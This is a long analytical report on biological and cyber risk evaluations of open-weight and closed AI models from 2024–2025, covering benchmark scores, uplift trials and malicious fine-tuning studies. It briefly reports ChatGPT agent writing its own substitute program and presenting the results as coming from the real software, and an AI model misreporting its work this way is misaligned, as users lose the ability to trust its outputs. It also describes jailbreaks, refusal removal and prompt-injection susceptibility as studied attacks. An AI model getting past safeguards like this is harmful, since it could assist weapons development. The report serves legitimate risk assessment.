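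Clark gave refusal figures only for R1-0528. Anthropic asked it 24 expert-level questions about biological weapons that specialists had rated as concerning, and it refused 4. Two Claude 4 models refused 13 and 12, or about half, although the member of Congress who raised the subject had assumed that Claude consistently refused such requests. The figures don't show whether any of the answers were correct.

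Even in an open-weight model, refusals affect people who use DeepSeek's own app or who would give up after the first refusal. Clark argued that a model without inhibitions could speed up an attacker's work even if it offered nothing new. That is possible, but Anthropic published no measurement of it.

Anthropic had reasons to make DeepSeek look bad. In the same answers, Clark asked Congress to limit China's access to advanced chips, and a finding that R1 was dangerous would have helped that case. This makes it more believable that R1 posed no materially new risk. But Anthropic did not publish R1's biology scores or describe how hard its team had tried to draw out the model's abilities. "Materially new" is also a judgement about marginal risk, and Clark did not say which existing models or sources Anthropic had compared R1 with.

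### The US government's tests

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), evaluates AI models for the US government. In September 2025 it published a comparison of R1, R1-0528 and DeepSeek V3.1 with four American models. V3.1 is a later model than the V3 released in December 2024, so its results do not apply to V3. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that CAISI ran the downloadable weights on local machines, so it tested the same files an attacker could use.

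CAISI's later *Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* lists results for the original R1 on two cyber benchmarks. CVE-Bench tests whether an agent can exploit known flaws in real software. Cybench is the set of 40 capture-the-flag challenges that Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2024. The table gives the percentage of tasks each model solved.

| Model | Release | Weights | CVE-Bench | Cybench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
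| DeepSeek R1 | January 2025 | open | 26.7 | 16.7 |
| DeepSeek R1-0528 | May 2025 | open | 36.0 | 35.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | August 2025 | open | 36.7 | 40.0 |
| gpt-oss | August 2025 | open | 42.2 | 49.5 |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | closed | 66.7 | 46.9 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | closed | 65.6 | 73.5 |

R1 was the weakest model on both tests. Its Cybench score was close to Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 7 out of 40 in the original study, although the two teams may have used different scaffolding and numbers of attempts. R1 could clearly exploit some known flaws, as Mistral Large 2 and Llama 3.1 405B had on Heckel's practice machines. Nothing in these scores suggests that R1 was near OpenAI's "High" threshold for cyber attacks.

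R1-0528 solved more than twice as many Cybench tasks as R1, although Clark described it as a slight modification of that model. This is a reason not to treat the January score as the limit of R1's ability. DeepSeek evidently could improve the model's hacking without designing a new one, and anyone who could afford to train R1 further may have been able to gain some of that ability.

NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* also reports that R1-0528 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models. R1-0528 was the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, so the original R1 was probably no more resistant. Like Anthropic's 24 questions, this test measures willingness to comply. It also doesn't account for fine-tuning, which had already removed gpt-oss's refusals.

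CAISI's best-known security finding is that agents built on R1-0528 were 12 times as likely as agents built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions planted in the material they were working with. This puts users of DeepSeek's models at risk, but it is not evidence that the models help attackers.

The Commerce Department presented the evaluation as proof that "American AI dominates", so it had a political interest in finding DeepSeek's models weak and unsafe. The cyber scores are easier to trust than the press release, because Cybench and R1's weights are public and other researchers can repeat the test. NIST's two summaries give no results for biological or chemical weapons. The closest result is on GPQA, the graduate-level science test, where R1 scored 72.6% and GPT-5 86.9%.

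### Judging a model without an assessment

Neither Clark nor CAISI gave results for Qwen 2.5 or the original V3. The models' developers didn't publish tests for dangerous capabilities. This isn't evidence in either direction, because a company that never publishes such tests will leave them out whether its model is harmless or not.

One option for an unassessed model is to compare it with similar ones that researchers have studied. DeepSeek's report on V3 is useful for this because the company ran all the models itself under the same conditions. The table shows the percentage of tasks each model got right on GPQA's hardest subset, SimpleQA (short factual questions) and SWE-bench Verified (repairs to real software).

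| Model | Weights | GPQA | SimpleQA | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 72B | open | 49.0 | 9.1 | 23.8 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | open | 51.1 | 17.1 | 24.5 |
| DeepSeek V3 | open | 59.1 | 24.9 | 42.0 |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | closed | 49.9 | 38.2 | 38.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | closed | 65.0 | 28.4 | 50.8 |

How similar two models are depends on the test. Qwen 2.5 matched GPT-4o on graduate-level science but answered only about a quarter as many factual questions correctly. Poor factual recall could be a serious weakness in a model used to plan a biological attack, since a novice may not notice fabricated answers.

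Qwen 2.5 most resembles Llama 3.1 405B, which gave no significant uplift in Meta's planning trial. This suggests that Qwen 2.5 wouldn't either, but the inference can't be stronger than the evidence about Llama, and the figures missing from Meta's trial leave the same uncertainty about both models.

V3 falls between Llama 3.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on all three tests. The comparison with Claude is only partly reassuring, because that version of Claude beat the average virologist on SecureBio's written troubleshooting test, and V3 might have come close. However, Anthropic had not judged any of its own models dangerous enough to need stronger protection. Amodei said in the February interview that the company was still at the second level of its safety policy and would move up only when a model reached specified capabilities.

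A stronger argument about V3 comes from R1, which DeepSeek made by giving V3's base model much more training in reasoning, and which rarely refused Anthropic's questions. If R1 added no material biological risk, then V3, with the same underlying knowledge and less ability to reason, very probably added none either. The argument extends to Qwen 2.5, which scored below V3 on all but one of DeepSeek's 22 benchmarks, but with a little less confidence because Alibaba trained it separately and on different data. Both conclusions depend on a single judgement by Anthropic, which published almost no figures to support it.

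General benchmarks can also mislead because a developer may have trained its model on far more virology than its science scores suggest, or may have concentrated on the benchmarks it planned to report. DeepSeek's researchers acknowledge that optimising for a fixed set of tests can give a false impression of what a model can do. CAISI later saw a similar pattern in DeepSeek V4, which looked level with leading American models on the benchmarks DeepSeek chose but worse on several that NIST added.

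Researchers can avoid most of these problems by testing the old weights directly. Anyone can still download Qwen 2.5, V3 and R1, whereas a closed model may become unavailable when its developer retires it. A model finished in 2024 also cannot have seen questions written in 2026, unless testers let it search the web.

Such a test would show what an attacker could do with the model now, but it is harder to work out what the model offered in December 2024. Testers would have to use only the scaffolding and fine-tuning methods available then, or they would credit the model with gains from later inventions. A trial with human volunteers would have another problem, because the control group would now have search engines that answer questions with newer AI models. If the control group did as well as the volunteers using V3, V3 might still have been useful when it came out.

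## How much fine-tuning and scaffolding could have added

Researchers mostly tested the open models of 2023 and 2024 as released, but an attacker can train a downloaded model further and build better tools around it. If these changes add much capability, the low scores from those years are less reassuring. OpenAI tried to measure the difference on its gpt-oss models in 2025. Its extra training raised some biology scores a lot, barely changed others, and improved hacking very little. Smaller experiments found larger gains in hacking, mostly on easy tasks.

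### What the early tests left out

Wallace and colleagues complain that developers estimated the harm from recent open-weight releases by reporting how often the models refused unsafe requests, citing the papers on Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama 3. This is a little unfair to Meta, which also ran trials with human participants. But in its autonomous hacking runs, Meta used one basic prompt and no fine-tuning. The researchers in the Llama 2 exercise went further in one respect by removing the refusals and trying a small amount of virology training.

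*Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) lists what seven earlier evaluations of hacking agents had allowed. Five gave the agent repeated attempts, and two varied the number of commands it could issue. None let the agent rewrite its instructions after a failure, train on its own successes or redesign its scaffolding. Llama 3.1 405B had only one attempt at each Cybench challenge.

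An attacker can do all of this without expert help, because software can check for the flag and select the successful runs for further training. A plan for a biological attack has no such automatic check, so someone has to grade it or try it.

### OpenAI takes the attacker's part

Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI tried to make the larger of the two versions as capable as possible in biology and hacking through further training, which it called malicious fine-tuning. It did this to estimate the worst that someone could do with the weights.

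Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker with strong technical skills, good training software, specialist data and at least $1 million for computing, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the original training took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia H100 processors. That would cost roughly $9.5 million at about $4.50 an hour, the price implied by Wei and colleagues' cost estimate. The assumed budget is therefore generous, since $1 million would buy about a tenth of the computing used in the original training. Few would-be attackers could do such fine-tuning themselves, but one skilled group could publish its modified weights for everyone else, as the makers of Spicyboros had done with Llama 2.

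After removing the refusals, OpenAI trained one version of the model to answer biology questions with a web browser. The training data came from experts and from laboratory protocols into which OpenAI's o3 model had inserted errors. Wallace and colleagues tested the model at each stage. The table shows the percentage of questions answered correctly or, for long-form questions, the percentage of marks earned.

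| Model | Tacit knowledge | Long-form threat questions | ProtocolQA, written answers | TroubleshootingBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss as released | 68.0 | 0.0 | 26.5 | 23.0 |
| gpt-oss, refusals removed | 67.0 | 62.5 | 22.5 | 23.7 |
| the same, with browsing | 75.4 | 66.9 | 25.6 | 24.6 |
| the same, with biology training | 75.7 | 71.5 | 28.2 | 25.7 |
| DeepSeek R1-0528 | 68.7 | 74.4 | 23.8 | 18.4 |
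| Kimi K2 | 74.6 | 66.6 | 15.4 | 18.3 |
| Qwen 3 Thinking | 67.8 | 76.8 | 22.1 | 16.7 |
| o3, refusals removed, with browsing | 76.9 | 72.0 | 39.2 | 32.2 |
| Expert benchmark | 80 | 20 | 54 | 36.4 |

Kimi K2 is an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. TroubleshootingBench has 52 questions about mistakes in laboratory protocols that scientists had used themselves and that are not online. The expert benchmarks were set in different ways. On tacit knowledge, for example, the 80% benchmark is the score for the answers that most experts chose, while an individual expert at the 80th percentile scored 63%.

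Removing the refusals accounts for most of the gain on the long-form questions. On tacit knowledge, browsing added 8.4 points and the biology training only 0.3. Scores on the two troubleshooting tests hardly rose, although OpenAI had made the protocols with planted errors specifically to fix this weakness. From start to finish, gpt-oss gained 1.7 points on ProtocolQA, or about two of 108 questions, and 2.7 points on TroubleshootingBench, or about one or two of 52.

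Letting several copies of the model vote on an answer didn't help either. The fully trained version still scored well below o3 on both troubleshooting tests, and o3 scored below the experts. On tacit knowledge, the two models were about a point apart, and OpenAI's paper and model card differ on which scored higher.

### The rivals had no such training

Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss would add little to what people could already download. But they tested R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 without browsing or further training, using only jailbreaks to get past their refusals. R1-0528 and Qwen 3 still matched the fully trained gpt-oss on the long-form questions, within the margin of error. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they underestimated these models' worst-case capabilities.

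The mistake was on the safe side for the decision about gpt-oss, since stronger rivals would make its marginal risk smaller. But it may have understated how capable open models already were. If browsing had helped R1-0528 on tacit knowledge as much as it helped gpt-oss, R1-0528 would have scored about 77%, level with o3.

OpenAI made a partial check by using Perplexity Deep Research, a commercial research tool that its maker implied was built on R1, to estimate what R1 could do with a browser. On four tests from SecureBio, the trained gpt-oss averaged only 3 to 5 points more than R1 with browsing and scored about the same as o3.

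### What an outside reviewer could check

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed OpenAI's method under a nondisclosure agreement that gave OpenAI approval over what METR published (METR, 2025). OpenAI asked for suggestions that it could carry out within 14 business days. METR made 17, and OpenAI adopted 9, including the extra training on faulty protocols.

METR's main remaining objection is that OpenAI has not published the scores that would have put a model at "High" in biology. OpenAI's advisers concluded that even the fine-tuned gpt-oss was below that level. OpenAI told METR that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" but did not share them. Outsiders can therefore see that gpt-oss did worse than experts at troubleshooting, but can't tell how much better it would have needed to be to reach "High".

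METR also points to a case that OpenAI left out of scope. A biology company might spend more than the assumed attacker to retrain the model for legitimate research, then publish the new weights, which someone else could misuse.

### Why hacking training did so little

For the hacking version, OpenAI gave gpt-oss a terminal and a browser and trained it on 264 capture-the-flag challenges. Its score on professional-level challenges held out of training rose slightly, within the margin of error, and stayed three points below o3's. OpenAI also built five simulated networks in which an agent had to chain several steps together, and every model scored zero on them without hints.

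Other methods, such as choosing the best of several proposed commands, added no more than four percentage points. Wallace and colleagues estimate that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional challenge to solve three-quarters of them. A well-funded attacker could afford that many attempts when searching public code for flaws, but hundreds of failures on a live system would probably attract attention.

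Removing refusals and adding web browsing, which had helped most in biology, added little or nothing here. The released model never refused the hacking tests. Even after OpenAI had trained it to use a browser on these challenges, it did not try to browse 74% of the time, and browsing helped it make progress only 4% of the time. Most of its failures were general mistakes, such as misjudging time limits, misusing tools and giving up too early.

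OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss extensively to reason and use tools before this experiment, so a little more training unsurprisingly changed little. Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 came out before this kind of reasoning training was common in open models. They may have had more room to improve, but we can't tell from the gpt-oss study how much.

### A model from 2024 and $36 of computing

Wei and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, a pre-2025 model that Alibaba had specialised for programming. They gave a hypothetical attacker eight hours on one H100 processor, costing less than $36, and no outside knowledge or stronger model to learn from. On 36 challenges from a contest for high-school students, the basic agent succeeded in 58% of single attempts. The best method raised this to at least 81%, a relative increase of more than 40%.

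Part of that gain comes from counting differently. The 58% is for one attempt per challenge, whereas the higher figure counts a challenge as solved if any of several attempts succeeds, as Fang and colleagues' best-of-five scores do.

Retries help an attacker who can start afresh each time, for instance when working on a copy of a program, but they help much less against a live system that locks an account after a few failures. Most of the improvement that $36 could buy depended on retries. The best method was to have the model rewrite its own instructions after each failure rather than simply try again.

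Fine-tuning helped too. Wei and colleagues trained the model on just 33 of its own successful runs, and it then did better on challenges it had not seen. When they trained it for twice as long, its attempts became more alike and extra retries helped less.

The main limitation is that the challenges were easy. OpenAI no longer reports scores on high-school challenges because they are too easy to be informative about risk. Wei and colleagues also tried more attempts and longer runs on two harder sets, including Cybench, with diminishing gains, but they did not measure the full $36 attack on those sets.

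### What better tools did for GPT-4

Scaffolding alone can greatly raise a model's score if the original test was restrictive enough. In *CYBERSECEVAL 2* (2024), Meta tested models including GPT-4 and Llama 3 70B. In some tasks, the model read a small program and had to give an input that would exploit a flaw in it, without first writing out any reasoning or running the program.

Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's Project Zero security team, thought this was unrealistically hard. Their system, Naptime, let a model reason at length, use a debugger, run small scripts and check whether its answer worked. The table shows average scores out of 1 on one set of these tasks, first in Meta's format and then with Naptime.

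| Model | Meta's format, 1 try | Meta's format, 20 tries | Naptime, 1 try | Naptime, 20 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.26 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.99 |

GPT-4 Turbo went from almost complete failure to a perfect score, but GPT-3.5 Turbo gained hardly anything beyond what it got from retries. Glazunov and Brand explain that a model benefits only if it makes a series of tool calls correctly, which smaller models could not do reliably. They also raised Gemini 1.5 Flash's score over 20 tries from 0.26 to 0.72 by adding a sentence to the prompt telling it to find and exploit a vulnerability.

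The gains were smaller on a harder set of programs. After Glazunov and Brand removed an unintended shortcut, GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.55 over 20 tries, compared with 0.32 with retries alone. They still thought such tools would have to improve substantially before making much difference to a security researcher's daily work.

Naptime included no open-weight models. Glazunov and Brand tried Mistral's models but could not get the agent to work reliably through the company's service, and they report no results for Llama. Llama 3.1 405B could operate a terminal well enough to break into some of Heckel's practice machines, so it might have gained more than GPT-3.5 Turbo did, but nobody has published a test of this.

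### Measuring gains in computing power

An extra ten points on a biology quiz and an extra ten on a hacking test are hard to compare. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, convert such gains into a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain. If a developer trains a model with an amount of computing *C*, and an improvement lifts its score to a level that would otherwise have required *C*′, then

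compute-equivalent gain = *C*′ / *C*.

Toolformer is one of their examples. Researchers fine-tuned a language model with 6.7 billion parameters to use a calculator, a search engine and a few other tools. Its original training had taken about 1.5 × 10²² arithmetic operations. On tests of facts, mathematics and dates, it then outperformed GPT-3, whose training had taken about 3.1 × 10²³, a gain of more than 20 times in training computation. The fine-tuning used about 10¹⁹ operations, less than a thousandth of the original training. But the model showed no significant gain on translation, although it had a translation tool.

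Most of the improvements that Davidson and colleagues reviewed helped a model more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have, and some helped more than a twentyfold increase. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. Davidson and colleagues suggest that developers leave a safety margin for what others may add later, and apply protections before a model reaches a dangerous level. The developer of an open-weight model has to leave that margin before release, because it can't add protections to copies already downloaded.

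Each gain applies to particular tasks, so these figures do not mean that any model can become 20 times better at helping an attacker. Davidson and colleagues had low confidence in individual estimates, which they derived from other people's experiments. It is also unclear how far the gains from several improvements add up. Many of the gains are relative to models that had not yet learned to follow instructions or reason in steps, so a finished model like Llama 3.1 already had some of them.

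### When extra effort pays off

The sceptical reply is that fine-tuning and scaffolding mainly release abilities a model already has. The gpt-oss results fit this view well. The model could answer questions about biological threats but refused to, so removing the refusals immediately added 62.5 points. It lacked obscure facts, and a browser supplied some of them. It was poor at working out why an experiment had failed, and neither the browser nor the special training helped much. In Naptime, GPT-4 Turbo had the skill to exploit the programs once it could run them, but GPT-3.5 Turbo mostly did not.

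The reply is weaker for reasoning than for knowledge. DeepSeek's reasoning training made V3-Base far better at mathematics, and its later work on R1 produced a model that was much better at hacking. Developers with enough skill and computing power can clearly train better reasoning into an existing model. But those were major projects by a leading AI company, and they took far more than $36 or a weekend of an attacker's time.

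Adding knowledge to a model may be easier or harder than the gpt-oss study suggests. OpenAI had filtered hazardous material out of the model's original training data and roughly halved several other biology datasets. Yet gpt-oss did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose data OpenAI had not cut in the same way. Wallace and colleagues take this as a hint that an attacker would gain little by restoring the biology data, but they did not try it, and they list that omission among the reasons they might have underestimated the worst case.

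### Llama 3.1 as a hacker

Llama 3.1 405B found 3 of Cybench's 40 flags. A 40% improvement, like the one Wei and colleagues achieved, would bring it to about 4. Isozaki and colleagues' better scaffolding raised the number of tasks it completed on two practice machines from 9 to 14, and the same proportional gain on Cybench would bring it to about 5. Doubling its score would bring it to 6, one fewer than Claude 3.5 Sonnet found.

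Llama's Cybench score would have had to rise more than sixfold to match the 49.5% that gpt-oss later scored in the US government's tests, which may have used more generous conditions. Even a version of gpt-oss specially trained for hacking solved none of OpenAI's simulated networks, and OpenAI judged it to be below "High". Naptime produced gains larger than sixfold, but it started from a test that forbade reasoning and tools. On Cybench, Llama could already write out its thoughts, run commands and respond to the output, so there was much less left to gain. Fine-tuning or scaffolding available in 2024 would very likely not have enabled it to automate attacks on well-defended targets.

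Using Llama 3.1, Heckel's agent sometimes took full control of easy target machines, which no novice in Meta's trial managed even with the model's advice. A beginner who could download a well-designed agent, instead of copying commands from a chat window, might have got noticeably more help with attacking old, unpatched machines than Meta's trial suggests.

### Llama 3.1 as a biology adviser

In biology, Meta had already given its planners much of what an attacker would add, including web search and relevant papers. If gpt-oss is a guide, more specialised training would have added only a few points on questions about laboratory problems.

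Refusals are the main uncertainty, because Meta did not say whether the planners in its trial had a version of Llama that answered everything. Such a version would have cost very little to make. If Llama often refused the planners' requests, the trial could have substantially underestimated how much it could help them, just as the released gpt-oss scored zero by refusing questions that it could answer quite well.

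Reasoning training might have helped more with troubleshooting, judging by o1-preview's score on BioLP-bench. But a Llama 3.1 with such training would probably have resembled DeepSeek R1, in which Anthropic saw no materially new risk.

The fine-tuned gpt-oss is another rough point of comparison for Llama 3.1 405B. As released, gpt-oss scored 80.1% on GPQA's hardest science questions, while Llama scored 51.1% in DeepSeek's tests. On short factual questions, gpt-oss scored 16.8% and Llama 17.1%. Llama was therefore much weaker at scientific reasoning and no better at recalling facts in general, although it might have known some hazardous biology that OpenAI had filtered out of gpt-oss. If OpenAI's best efforts left gpt-oss below the "High" threshold, the same efforts would probably have left Llama below it too.

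This conclusion is less certain than the one about hacking, because the strongest models were much closer to the threshold in biology. According to METR, o3 had beaten the expert baseline on all of OpenAI's four biology tests except ProtocolQA. In hacking, no model had solved any of the simulated networks unaided.

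## The closed models of 2025 that developers placed near the biological threshold

Between February and August 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each announced that a closed model was close to the level at which it might help people make biological weapons. None of the three companies found that a model had definitely crossed its threshold. The announcements help in judging the open-weight models of 2024, because the closed models were considerably better at research and laboratory problems.

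| Model | Announced in 2025 | Developer's decision | Had it crossed the threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI deep research | February | Medium risk | No, but "on the cusp" |
| Claude Opus 4 | May | Stronger safeguards as a precaution | Anthropic could not rule it out |
| ChatGPT agent | July | Treated as High as a precaution | OpenAI had no "definitive evidence" |
| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | August | Extra safeguards as a precaution | Google could not rule it out, but later concluded that it had not |

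### OpenAI's warning about deep research

Deep research, a tool built on an early version of OpenAI's o3 model, searches the web in many steps and then writes a report with citations. In its *Deep Research System Card* (2025), which describes the model's safety tests, OpenAI rated the model Medium for biology because it could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat. OpenAI added that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices do the same, which would raise their rating to High, and that it expected them to reach that level soon.

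The test results were mixed. On 350 virology troubleshooting questions from SecureBio, a version of deep research without the final safety training scored 62%, about 21 points more than GPT-4o. The human average was 40%. (Scores are higher on these questions than on the VCT because each has only one right answer.) OpenAI reports that deep research with browsing scored 72% on the company's own questions about tacit knowledge, which beat most individual experts but fell short of the 80% for their combined answers. When the model had to explain in writing how to correct a faulty laboratory protocol, it scored 28%, compared with a median of 42% among 19 scientists with doctorates.

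Outside experts who saw these results and briefly used the model thought it would not fully enable an average novice. Another group tried 31 scenarios for designing new threats and rated none of the model's attempts high or critical.

In February, OpenAI's rules allowed it to release only models it rated Medium or lower with their safeguards in place. It revised the rules in April, and its *o3 and o4-mini system card* placed both models below High in every category. In June, Axios reported in *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* (2025) that the company's head of safety systems said he expected some of o3's successors to reach High.

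### Anthropic's planning trial

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with protections it calls ASL-3, short for AI Safety Level 3. They include filters that block a narrow range of conversations about weapons, and tighter security to prevent theft of the model's weights. Anthropic explains in *Activating ASL3 protections* that it had not determined whether Opus 4 needed these protections, and might remove them if it later found the model was below the threshold.

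The most direct evidence came from a trial in which novices planned how to acquire a biological weapon. Anthropic gave groups of 8 to 10 people up to two days to write a detailed plan. The control group used basic internet resources. The other groups also had a version of Claude without safeguards but with extended reasoning and research tools. The consultancy Deloitte scored the plans against a detailed list of the key steps.

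Anthropic measured uplift as the average score with Claude divided by the average score with the internet alone. For Opus 4, these scores were 63% and 25%, an uplift of about 2.5 times.

| Group | Average score | Gain over control, in points | Uplift ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 25% ± 13% | | |
| With Claude Sonnet 3.7 | not given | not given | 1.53 |
| With Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% ± 11% | 17 | 1.70 |
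| With Claude Opus 4 | 63% ± 13% | 38 | 2.53 |

Sonnet 3.7 came out in February 2025. Its ratio comes from an earlier round of the trial that Deloitte rescored. Sonnet 4 is a smaller model that came out alongside Opus 4. Anthropic concluded that neither Sonnet model needed ASL-3 protections.

Anthropic's analysis suggested that a ratio of up to 2.8 would keep the risk acceptable, while a ratio of 5 or more would add significant risk. Opus 4's ratio was below 2.8, but Anthropic considered it too close to that limit to rule out the need for stronger protections.

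A gain of 38 points is hard to dismiss as chance, even with such small groups, but the exact ratio is much less certain. If the ± figures are standard deviations and each group had nine people, a rough 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from 1.75 to 3.6, which includes the 2.8 limit. The ratio also depends heavily on the control group's score. If that group had averaged 22% instead of 25%, Opus 4's ratio would have been 2.9.

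The trial could clear a model or leave the question open, but it couldn't have shown that a model was above the upper limit. The control group scored 25%, so even perfect plans would have produced a ratio of only 4. Anthropic also gave an alternative limit, a "raw uplift" of 0.8. If that means the difference between the average scores, the largest possible value was 0.75.

Scoring choices also affected the ratios. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Anthropic releases Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking*, gives Sonnet 3.7's original ratio as about 2.1. Deloitte's updated scoring reduced it to 1.53, a larger change than the gap between Opus 4's ratio and the 2.8 limit.

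The scores measured how much of a plan was sound, so a ratio of 2.53 does not mean that Opus 4 made an attack 2.53 times as likely to succeed. Every participant's plan had at least one critical failure. If those failures would have stopped the attacks, a better score might not have changed the chance of success. A better plan might still help someone with more than two days to find and fix the remaining mistakes.

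### Anthropic's other evidence

Opus 4 also did well on two long virology tasks that combined design work with laboratory protocols. Anthropic treated a score below 50% as reassuring and one above 80% as a sign that the model had reached the threshold. Opus 4 scored 83% on one task and 72% on the other, while Sonnet 4 scored 55% and 63.5%. Most of the improvement came from the design work.

In these scores, a model got credit if any of its five attempts succeeded. A novice, unlike an expert, may not be able to tell which of five answers is best. Anthropic makes this point about another biology test, where it preferred the average score because an attacker could not check which answers were right.

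Deloitte's biosecurity staff spent three days questioning the models. They thought Opus 4 substantially increased the risk in some parts of the process but made critical errors that would still have prevented many people from succeeding.

Opus 4 answered 17 of 33 questions about biological weapons better than experts did, far fewer than the 27 that would have concerned Anthropic. The October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet had done so on 18. Anthropic considers this test unreliable because the marking varied, but the result is a reason to doubt that the newer model was better at everything an attacker would need.

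### OpenAI treats ChatGPT agent as High

ChatGPT agent, which OpenAI released in July 2025, combined deep research's web searches with the ability to operate a browser and run programs. OpenAI treated it as High capability in biology and chemistry and turned on the corresponding safeguards (*ChatGPT Agent System Card*, 2025).

The scores alone would not have required this decision. ChatGPT agent did no better than earlier models on the virology troubleshooting questions. It scored highest on correcting protocols, but still below the median expert. On tacit knowledge it beat most individual experts, as its predecessors had, but not the experts' combined answers.

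SecureBio's testers found that ChatGPT agent was better than o3 at tasks that depended on gathering information and about as good at other tasks. They gave it ten very hard biology questions whose answers were scattered across the scientific literature or appeared in a single paper. It answered four correctly, while o3 averaged 1.5. The comparison favoured ChatGPT agent because SecureBio had deliberately picked questions that o3 usually got wrong. Two virologists also noticed that ChatGPT agent cited its sources more accurately than earlier models and could handle several related requests at once.

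Seven other experts spent three to five hours each with a version of the model that did not refuse requests. They rated its success on the tasks they tried at about 7.7 out of 10 and thought it would most help people who already had laboratory experience. Its mistakes could still waste months of a fairly experienced person's work and thousands of dollars. The experts were most worried about a resourceful, persistent novice.

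OpenAI's main argument was that small improvements add up. Its earlier models were already close to the High threshold, and each new one was slightly better. If the company had asked only whether the latest improvement was large, it could have passed the threshold without noticing. Marginal-risk comparisons between successive open-weight releases have the same weakness.

### Google's early warning and its later reversal

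Google sets an "alert threshold" below each of its critical capability levels, so that it has time to investigate before a model becomes dangerous. A model would reach the critical level for biological and similar weapons if it could help an attacker with few resources enough to substantially increase their ability to cause mass casualties. Gemini 2.5 Pro had not reached that critical level. In August 2025, Google released Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, which considers several possible answers in parallel before responding, and found that it had reached the alert threshold.

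According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025), the decision rested mainly on the model's general capabilities and the opinions of 15 experts, 8 internal and 7 external. They worked through attack scenarios with the model, then estimated how much it would improve an attacker's chances and how much time it would save. They found the model substantially more helpful than web searches at some stages. Google did not publish their estimates, and the experts disagreed about how likely an attack was to succeed without the model. Outside testers found that some of the model's answers contained errors that only an expert would notice.

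Google could not yet tell whether Deep Think had reached the critical level, so it added safeguards while it investigated. In November, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) announced that further analysis had confirmed that Deep Think had not reached that level.

The newer Gemini 3 Pro did not reach the alert threshold, although it did significantly better than Deep Think on LAB-Bench and about the same on the VCT. Its lower classification therefore does not show that it knew less biology. Between the two classifications, Google had revised its method to focus on the extra harm a model might cause in the real world rather than on its capabilities alone. Outside testers thought Gemini 3 Pro might save trained people time but was of little use to people with less training, and sometimes hindered them. This supports the lower classification, but outsiders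 cannot tell how Google would have classified the model under the old method.

### How the open models of 2024 compare

No published biological test covers both these closed models and the best open-weight models of late 2024. Wallace and colleagues tested o3 alongside open models, but those models were from mid-2025. The available comparisons for DeepSeek V3, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 are indirect.

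The closest biological comparison is with Yi-34B, an open model from 2023. It scored 76.3% on WMDP's questions about hazardous biology, and deep research scored 90%. Corrected for guessing, the scores are 68% and 87%. The best open models of late 2024 would probably have scored in between, but this test was already too easy to separate strong models well.

DeepSeek V3 scored 42% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, and deep research scored 68%, although OpenAI used a slightly smaller set of tasks and its own scaffolding. The gap suggests that deep research was much better at sustained technical work, but it is little evidence of how the two compare in virology.

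GPT-4o allows another indirect comparison between the open models and deep research. It scored close to Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 and below V3 on general science, and about 21 points below deep research on virology troubleshooting. If Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 were also similar to GPT-4o in virology, they were far behind deep research. V3 may have been somewhat closer.

Claude Sonnet 3.7's ratio of 1.53 did not worry Anthropic. Its predecessor, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, outscored V3 in late 2024 on all three of the general tests in DeepSeek's comparison, so V3's ratio would probably have been no higher than 1.53, well below Anthropic's threshold. But a ratio of 1.5 would still mean that V3 had helped novices write better plans, and Meta's trial of Llama 3.1 may have been too small to detect an improvement of that size.

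### What had changed since 2024

Deep research, Opus 4 and ChatGPT agent could reason at length before answering. This seems to have helped with troubleshooting, which requires a model to consider several explanations for a failed experiment. GPT-4o had scored 17% on BioLP-bench, which tests models on faulty protocols. OpenAI reports that o3-mini, a small reasoning model from early 2025, and all later OpenAI models beat the human score of 38.4%. OpenAI warns that the questions were public, so the models may have seen some in training.

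The newer models could also browse the web, though this added only four points to deep research's score on tacit knowledge, three on WMDP and one on correcting protocols. Browsing helped more when the answer was in an obscure paper, as SecureBio found with ChatGPT agent. People who used Llama 2 in 2023 had wasted time looking for papers that did not exist, so accurate citations removed one of the main obstacles for a novice. But when ChatGPT agent could not install a piece of biological design software, it wrote its own substitute and presented the results as if they came from the real program.

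An attacker could have added a web browser to an open model, and Meta's planners already had one. Reasoning was harder to add, and Anthropic judged that even DeepSeek's R1, which had it, posed no materially new risk.

### Were the developers too cautious?

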